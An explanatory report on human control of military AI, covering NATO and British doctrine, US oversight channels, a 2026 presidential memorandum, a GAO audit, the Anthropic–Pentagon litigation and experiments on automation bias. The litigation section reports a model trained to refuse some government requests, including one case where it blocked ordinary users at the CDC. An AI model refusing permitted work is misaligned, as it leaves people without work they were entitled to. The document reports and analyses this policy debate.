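NATO's joint targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, sets out a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's intent. In the fourth phase, a commander decides which forces to use. Software can prepare material for any phase, but the doctrine assumes that a commander makes the decision. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like Directive 3000.09, it does not require a person to approve each attack.

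NATO members also keep their own laws and may limit what their forces do. If one ally requires human approval for every strike and another accepts human monitoring instead, they can still share a picture of the battlefield, but the first has to decide whether its analysts may supply targets to the second's drones. A single level of human control for the whole coalition would be simpler, but it would have to meet the strictest member's requirements or leave that member out.

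Britain uses NATO doctrine with some national additions. According to Semafor, British officials are considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. Britain's 2022 published policy contains no such general requirement, so the officials may be thinking of stricter internal rules or practice. In February, the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomy, and the armed forces minister, Al Carns, has suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify taking people out of the decision, according to TecnoAndroid.

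Britain is buying software for the part of targeting that doctrine leaves to commanders. In January it named 26 companies to develop decision support for Asgard, a programme to find and strike targets faster and at longer range. Computer Weekly reports that the contracts focus on the "Decide" part of the "Sense-Decide-Effect" cycle. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, identifies frictions that could arise in a war with Russia from automation and from shortening the time for decisions. In June, the head of the British armed forces argued for faster adoption of AI, but admitted to a slight, secret hope that those who expect limits to its growth are right (Ministry of Defence, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026).

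China's public texts combine similar ambitions with firmer language on control. Its 2019 defence white paper says that war is moving towards "informationised" forms, built around networks and data, and that "intelligent" warfare is on the horizon. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can stop them at any time. Read literally, this is stricter than Directive 3000.09, because it would rule out the drone with no radio link. But Chinese commanders do not take their orders from a diplomatic paper. The armed forces' joint operations outline, issued in 2020, is not public, so outsiders can't check whether a brigade commander must approve each strike. Western officials who say that rivals will not keep a human in the loop have not published evidence that would settle the question.

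## How do governments, legislatures and courts control military autonomy?

To limit how armed forces use autonomous machines, outsiders have to know what they are doing and have the power to stop it. In the United States, few outsiders have both. Government auditors can question the people who run a targeting project but can't halt it. Congress can halt almost any project but may not hear of a decision until weeks later. A software company can refuse to supply more software but may not know how soldiers are using what they already have.

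### The channels of control

The president can act fastest, because executive orders and presidential memoranda bind the whole executive branch, including the armed forces, without a vote in Congress. But the next president can cancel them just as easily. President Biden signed a memorandum on AI in national security in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it less than two years later.

Congress can pass laws that outlast a president, and no agency may spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress could, for instance, forbid the Army to spend any money on the vehicle-hunting drone with no radio link, but its members would first have to know about the drone. The department may limit reports on its most secret programmes to the chair and senior minority-party member of each of the four committees that handle defence, a total of eight of Congress's 535 members.

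Courts act only when somebody with a legal grievance sues, and American judges are very reluctant to review attacks. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the dismissal of a suit by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in an American drone strike, because it regarded the decision to strike as a political question outside the courts' authority. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but called congressional oversight "a joke". Judges are more willing to review government purchasing, which is why the best-known court case touching on autonomous weapons is about a supplier.

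| Channel | What its users can learn | What they can stop | How secrecy limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential orders | Whatever officials pass up to the White House | Any project or use, at once | Hardly at all, but the public may not see classified parts |
| Laws and budgets | What the department reports, and what witnesses tell hearings | Any project, by banning it or refusing the money | Few members learn of the most secret programmes |
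| Reporting duties | The items that a statute lists | Nothing directly | Details can go into a classified annex |
| Auditors | Files, interviews and survey answers | Nothing; they make recommendations | Published reports may leave out or black out findings |
| Courts | The evidence in the case | An unlawful official act, if the right person sues | The government can withhold state secrets, and judges defer to it on security |
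| Contracts | Often very little once the product is on a classified network | Future sales, and uses that the contract forbids if the customer complies | The supplier may not know of a breach |

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the revision of Directive 3000.09 and sets out four "pillars" for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under adoption, they must find more uses for AI and remove barriers to it. Under adaptation, they must tailor commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers to their own work. Under assurance, they must use systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test them to confirm it. Under accountability, they must not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

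The accountability pillar holds commanders responsible only for meeting obligations that concern the constitutional rights and privacy of Americans. It does not mention mistaken attacks, so a commander's duties regarding such attacks still come from the law of armed conflict, the directive and military orders.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take "corrective action as needed". Patriot meets this definition if its operator has time to notice a mistake and stop the engagement. The drone with no radio link fails it if somebody must be able to correct the drone in flight, but arguably meets it if it is enough for engineers to study its strikes afterwards and change the software before the next flight. The memorandum does not specify when correction must be possible or who must be able to make it.

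The rule in the assurance pillar that matters most to suppliers requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. These requirements apply regardless of the company's intentions.

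If a supplier could switch off targeting software remotely, it might do so over an unpaid bill in the middle of an air raid, and soldiers could die. But without that switch, the supplier also couldn't withdraw a version it had just found to confuse ambulances with troop carriers. It would have to warn the government and rely on it to act in time. The rule against such switches does not affect the forces' own ability to turn a system off.

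The rule is harder to apply to a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The developer may have no access to the model once it is on a military network, but the refusals are part of the product the developer delivered.

Another clause requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. An agency can end a contract for default, if the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. It may make exceptions of up to a year, for example when an operation depends on the product. The agency head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

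The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this clause as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum isn't worded that way, and a single refusal might not count as a repeated pattern. But a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake may not want to risk even one refusal.

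Supporters point to the memorandum's quality requirements. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents it as giving forces the most advanced AI while ensuring they use it responsibly. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical experts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" with the Biden memorandum and that the new one stresses the right things about testing and controllability.

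The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* finds the newer directive more restrained than Trump's earlier ones, partly because of its termination clause. That clause seems an odd sign of caution, since officials could use it against a supplier that insists on safety limits.

Critics are more concerned with what Trump cancelled. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, the Biden memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum has no such framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise argues that the priority has shifted from governance to speed of adoption.

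EPIC's is the stronger criticism because an auditor can check compliance with a list of prohibited uses, while "robust" and "steerable" can be interpreted in many ways. The memorandum did order a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements, which could restore some of what was lost. It also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never know all of its rules. Nobody can sue to enforce any of them, because the memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights.

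### What Congress hears about waivers

According to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, Congress requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the autonomy directive, Directive 3000.09, or under a directive that replaces it. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can add a classified annex.

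The committees have no power under this section to block a waiver. If the deputy secretary waived the senior review for the vehicle-hunting drone on 1 March, the committees might not hear of it until 31 March, after the drone had been in use for a month. The preceding section of the US Code requires the secretary to report certain lethal operations within 48 hours, so a shorter deadline for reporting waivers should be workable.

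A bigger weakness is that the duty applies only to waivers. Officials who decide that a weapon is semi-autonomous, or that one of the exemptions covers it, do not need a waiver and so do not have to send a notice. If the revised directive abolished the senior review, there would be nothing to waive. Lawyers could also argue for some time over whether decisions by the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board count as waivers "under" the directive.

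The same law partly fills these gaps by expanding separate reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports must now also cover legal reviews.

Members of Congress can also question the department or its suppliers directly. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies seemed to have put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. Suppliers may soon be less forthcoming, because an executive order of 20 November requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work or communications with the executive branch, according to a later alert from Crowell & Moring. Contractors must also withhold from Congress any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. The order covers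 all federal contractors, but it came about six weeks before Democrats take over the committees that can issue subpoenas.

### The October 2026 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October, examined how far the Pentagon follows its own guidance on "responsible AI". The auditors interviewed officials, checked progress against a 2022 plan and surveyed ten projects, one from each of ten parts of the department. Those projects make up fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February.

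The 2022 plan contained 64 actions, such as developing tools and processes for applying the department's ethical principles. In April 2026, nearly four years later, 29 of them (45%) were still incomplete, according to Military Times. The figure measures administrative progress more than danger, because a missing handbook and a missing test procedure each count as one action.

The survey answers are more informative about individual projects. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets. Those six projects are not necessarily more worrying than the rest, because their teams have at least looked for risks, and it's hard to believe that the other projects had none.

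Staffing is the clearest failure. The Responsible AI Division, which supports this work across the department, had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts in February. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. The department's working council on responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

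The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. GAO cannot compel the department to act, but it can ask Congress to do so, as it did for some of its earlier recommendations. Those concern who handles collaboration on AI and who identifies the AI workforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The tenets come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction, so a project that ignores them does not necessarily break a rule.

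Auditors also depend on which uses of AI the defence department counts. Most large federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but the department is exempt, as GAO noted in an earlier report. The department's own auditor, the DoD Office of Inspector General, has evaluated the department's AI office, but the evaluation is public only in redacted form.

### The Anthropic dispute

Since 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the early history. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance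 of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the Pentagon's AI office. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January required every contract for AI services to include a clause permitting any lawful use.

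A military operation abroad added to the mistrust. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in the operation. Press reports in the court record identify it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei has said that Anthropic "never raised objections to particular military operations".

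Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

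Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. She ruled for it again in a final judgment on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no statutory basis for designating it a supply chain risk. She also found that Anthropic had no back door into the military's version of Claude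 and could not directly see how the department used it. Only the contract prevented the department from using Claude in autonomous warfare. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the other designation, refusing on 8 April to suspend it while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a time of war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

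Much of that ruling depends on the word "manipulate". The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or deny its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, such as planting malicious code. The majority replied that deliberately training Claude to refuse some tasks, as Anthropic does, is manipulation, however good the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, saying the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

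The two courts were partly considering different restrictions. Lin was right that the ban on autonomous warfare was only a promise by the customer, and the D.C. Circuit was right that Claude is trained to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had blocked government users more than once. One known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

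Both judgments can stand because only the statute in the California case refers to an "adversary". The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy it, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the September ruling was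 the latest decision. Neither court has decided whether the armed forces may use fully autonomous weapons.

### May a supplier set limits on military use?

The government's main argument is that public officials, rather than suppliers, should decide which lawful military operations go ahead. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a defence secretary's budget, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations to support, each would have a small share of command without any public responsibility for the result.

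The department also needs to know that a system will work. Suppose its contract for a model forbids "lethal autonomous warfare", and its staff use the model to rank targets. They then connect the rankings to drones that attack unless an officer objects within a minute. Most people would call the drones autonomous weapons, because the officer is on the loop, but the model only supplies a list. A lawyer could argue that the contract forbids this use or that it allows it, and nobody would want to have that argument during a battle.

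Officials also say that the law already sets the limits. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not "want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If so, Anthropic's restriction would have barely constrained the department. But neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each attack, so "all lawful uses" permits more than Parnell said the department wanted, and the next secretary may want to use that latitude.

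Anthropic's best argument was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei told the department this, and said the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models fail. A manufacturer can likewise warn against firing a missile beyond a certain range without usurping the commander's authority. But this argument justifies a limit only while the model is unreliable, and the Pentagon's testers should be able to check whether it is. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, which is a good reason for a company to refuse a sale but a weaker reason to expect a government to accept its terms. Amodei seems to have accepted this, since he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

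Others worry about the precedent. Seventeen former security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, told the court that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could bring a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The majority's reading of "manipulate" is very broad. Developers commonly train their models to refuse help with biological weapons, for example, and that is also a deliberate change to what the product will do. The statute also requires the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Those requirements matter much more if almost every AI company meets the definition.

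The department was entitled to stop buying Claude. Why it also had to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it is much less clear, since Amodei was offering an orderly departure. A supplier's terms are a poor way to control autonomous weapons. They cover one product, the supplier can't see whether the customer complies, and Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A limit written by Congress would bind the department whichever model it bought, and voters could hold somebody responsible for it.

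### Parliamentary control in Britain

British ministers sit in Parliament and need the support of the House of Commons to stay in office, so members can question the ministers in charge of the armed forces in person. They can also request written answers, like the one in which Luke Pollard defended autonomy. Select committees take evidence from officials and outside experts, and the National Audit Office examines spending. In 2023 a House of Lords committee spent most of the year on AI in weapon systems. It recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and give Parliament enough information to scrutinise them. The government had to reply in public but could reject the advice, and it declined to adopt a definition.

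Parliament has more formal power than Congress in one respect, because the Commons can bring down the whole government. It rarely comes close to doing so, since the governing party usually has a majority. No law requires a vote before British forces go into action. In 2013 the Commons voted against strikes on Syria and the government did not carry them out, but in 2018 ministers ordered strikes there without asking the Commons first. Ministers can also change the 2022 policy on autonomous weapons without a vote. No British statute requires them to report exceptions to that policy, whereas an American defence secretary who grants a waiver must give Congress the reason in writing.

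British secrecy is also stricter in some ways. The government does not publish its legal reviews of weapons and normally refuses to discuss special forces. Members of Parliament can press ministers for answers, but they have to know what to ask. The Dutch parliament faced the same problem after a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015. About 70 civilians died, and the defence ministry did not publicly confirm that a Dutch aircraft was responsible until 2019.

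## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation exercise judgment?

Officials often respond to worries about AI in targeting by pointing to the person who approves each strike. How reassuring that is depends on what the person does before approving. An officer exercises judgment by checking a recommended target against fresh images, but not by approving it after a glance, although the log will contain the same entry in both cases.

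### What judgment requires

To exercise judgment, an approver needs enough time to reach a different conclusion from the machine's. They also need information that does not come from the machine, because someone who rechecks the same screen will usually repeat the same mistake. They have to understand where the system tends to fail, have the authority to refuse, and expect no punishment for a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong.

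Bad design can make judgment impossible. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver is formally in charge but has neither the time nor the awareness to avoid a crash, and then takes the blame for the designer's fault. Researchers call this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact.

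Deciding earlier also gives a person more time to think but less information. A planner who sets a drone's limits the day before has hours to think but does not know who will be on the road, while an operator watching live video can see who is there but may have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while letting people adjust the plan at the last minute.

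Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, add that people must keep the authority to question or override recommendations, particularly when time is short. That authority is of little use if analysts risk blame for exercising it. Suppose an analyst rejects a correct nomination and the rocket launcher then kills ten soldiers. Investigators will ask why the analyst ignored the software. If the analyst instead approves a wrong nomination, some of the blame can fall on the software, its supplier and the chain of command. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, call this protection from guilt "moral buffering", and it gives a nervous analyst a reason to agree with the machine.

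### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed test. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. Each person answered, usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

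People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds where they could. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. But the drop at the high end is based on few people, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI knowledge and experience, which runs to 1. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, since it includes people who corrected their own mistakes. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

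Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

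The cadets did better, but it is hard to say why. They took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference in practice scores but not for nationality.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more alarming results from civilians in a simulated drone campaign. Participants saw eight images in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether it had been enemy or civilian. They heard a robot's opinion and answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random,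 and it had told participants that it could make mistakes.

When a robot disagreed with them, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423. Accuracy fell from 72% on first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online. Making the robot more human mattered little, since people reversed 65% of their identifications even when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

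The results of the aircraft and drone experiments probably differ so much because participants could check the advice more easily in the aircraft experiment. In its easier rounds, the evidence was still on the screen when the advice arrived. In the drone simulation, the symbol had disappeared by then, and people had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's confident advice. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it at first, at about 49% on a confidence scale, against 66% for those who kept theirs. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting, but an analyst looking at a blurred image of a building may be just as unsure.

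Dobos and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets 20-second videos of someone approaching friendly troops, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those an object-recognition program produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels detectably changed the cadets' decisions. The cadets could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, so they had little need for a label. With only 81 cadets, however, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

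These experiments may understate the problem in a targeting cell. In the aircraft and drone tests, people gave their own answer before receiving advice, but targeting software usually presents its nomination first. They also used the adviser for at most 12 rounds in one sitting, while an analyst may use the same software for months. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), over-reliance on an AI that recommends a final decision grows with repeated use, even when the sessions are short. Reliable software may make this worse, because a long run of correct nominations leaves an analyst less prepared for a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

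### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject machines that are right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

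The best evidence from military personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare*, which ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but does not give the size of the effect. The result suggests that people become more careful as the expected harm rises, which is encouraging. But participants knew that nobody would die, and they did not face the pressure a headquarters might apply to keep up with a list of targets.

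Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, so the cadets' advantage seemed to disappear. The figures probably overstate aversion in both groups. According to the paper, the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The analysis includes 516. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be rounds in which a cadet was already right and kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

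In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. That attitude is sensible, but a tired officer who holds it could still approve a recommendation too quickly, so surveys of attitudes do not settle how officers would behave.

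### When is it right to defer?

Following a machine is not a failure of judgment if the machine is usually right. Suppose a person working alone classifies vehicles correctly with probability h, a machine does so with probability m, and their errors are unrelated. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The chance that it is the machine is:

m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

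The table uses the cadets' practice score of 77% for the person.

| Machine's accuracy | How often person and machine disagree | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 77% | 35% | 50% |
| 90% | 28% | 73% |
| 99% | 24% | 97% |

A person who overruled the 99% accurate machine whenever they disagreed would be wrong in 97% of those cases and would reduce the team's accuracy to 77%. A person who always deferred would keep it at 99% but would catch none of the machine's mistakes, so the approval would add nothing. The person improves on the machine only by recognising in which disagreements the machine has made the mistake, for instance because a patrol has just radioed that the lorry is carrying flour.

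A high approval rate is poor evidence of automation bias, because an analyst who approves 98% of nominations may be careless or may be working with very good software. To tell which, a commander could plant known errors among the nominations and count how many the analyst catches and how many correct nominations the analyst rejects.

We can learn little from the experiments about whether people or real targeting systems are more accurate, because the researchers chose how often the machine was right. Kahn and colleagues cite a comparison in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. That is a large gain in productivity, but it doesn't establish whether the Maven team or the older cell would pick the wrong building more often.

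Several people can also make the same mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. The reports may have been less independent than they seemed, because everyone expected the enemy to appear. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close combat.

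### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Reducing aversion helps only if the additional recommendations people accept are right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is most useful when it points to something a person can check, so "launch rail visible on the roof" is more useful to an analyst than "94% similar to known launchers".

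The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The matched civilians switched at almost the same rate whatever the description. The researchers randomised both the description and whether the advice was right, so the description was uninformative. The cadets still responded sensibly to what they were told, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign of good calibration. Armed forces that display such labels therefore have to keep them accurate, for example by not showing a recogniser's score from desert tests when it is used in a town.

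A forced delay could give people time to think before they see the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance on AI, but its participants were planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants committed to an answer first and still reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed, which suggests that committing first is not enough. A delay helps more if the person can use it to obtain another image or call the patrol, and it does little harm when the target cannot move.

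The benefit of a second reviewer depends almost entirely on whether they judge independently of the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 wrong recommendations. If the two work independently and either can refuse, about 4 get through. If the second sees the first's approval and follows it, all 20 still get through. Two independent reviewers also reject more correct recommendations. If each wrongly refuses 10 of every 100, together they refuse 19.

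*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on conflicting advice, gives some indirect support for a second opinion. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a command simulation, 41 with a talking robot as their assistant and 21 with a human assistant. In an imaginary war, they then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. Sacrificing all the civilians would kill 4 million people, and sacrificing all the soldiers would kill 6 million.

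The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets (48%) changed their answers, with almost no difference between those advised by the robot and those advised by the person. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. A cadet who heard only the first recommendation might therefore have acted on an answer that the second would have changed. But the second recommendation was also closer to what most cadets had wanted at the start, and everyone heard the two in the same order. Tossell and colleagues suggest presenting competing considerations at the same time. This would be easy to try in a targeting cell, where software could show the strongest evidence against a target beside the evidence for it.

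The case for training rests mainly on the West Point comparison, which did not assign people to be trained or left untrained. The earlier nine-country survey suggests that reliance on AI rises with a little knowledge and falls only with a lot. If so, a short introductory course could make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Practice with a particular system's mistakes seems more promising than general lessons about AI, though neither experiment tested it.

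Limiting the number of systems per operator can give each operator more time to check recommendations. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot whose drones supply a rapid list of targets, including a civilian aircraft wrongly marked as a threat. The pilot could plausibly miss the error in the rush, but the example does not establish whether a pilot can manage two drones or six. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people each guided several simulated aircraft past enemy fire while an artificial teammate suggested routes, but the study examined the teammate's rank and human likeness rather than how many aircraft a person can manage. An armed force could use a similar simulation to set a limit, by planting errors and adding aircraft until crews start to miss the errors.

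### Where was the choice made?

All these remedies concern the person at the end of the process. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that this focus is too narrow. Bode defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act. When officers work with software, they share that capacity with it, because the decision comes out of their interaction and neither would have reached it alone. Adding a person at the last step may make the process look controlled without changing it much, and focusing on that person distracts from earlier steps such as preparing the data.

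Suppose software scores 200 buildings in a district as possible command posts and shows an officer the top ten. The officer studies each one carefully, rejects two and approves eight. Nobody looks at the other 190 buildings, though a count of approvals would show ten human decisions and a healthy rate of refusal. The list also depends on an engineer's choice to give a lot of weight to mobile phone traffic, so a busy block of flats could reach the top ten while a real command post that used only cables was left out.

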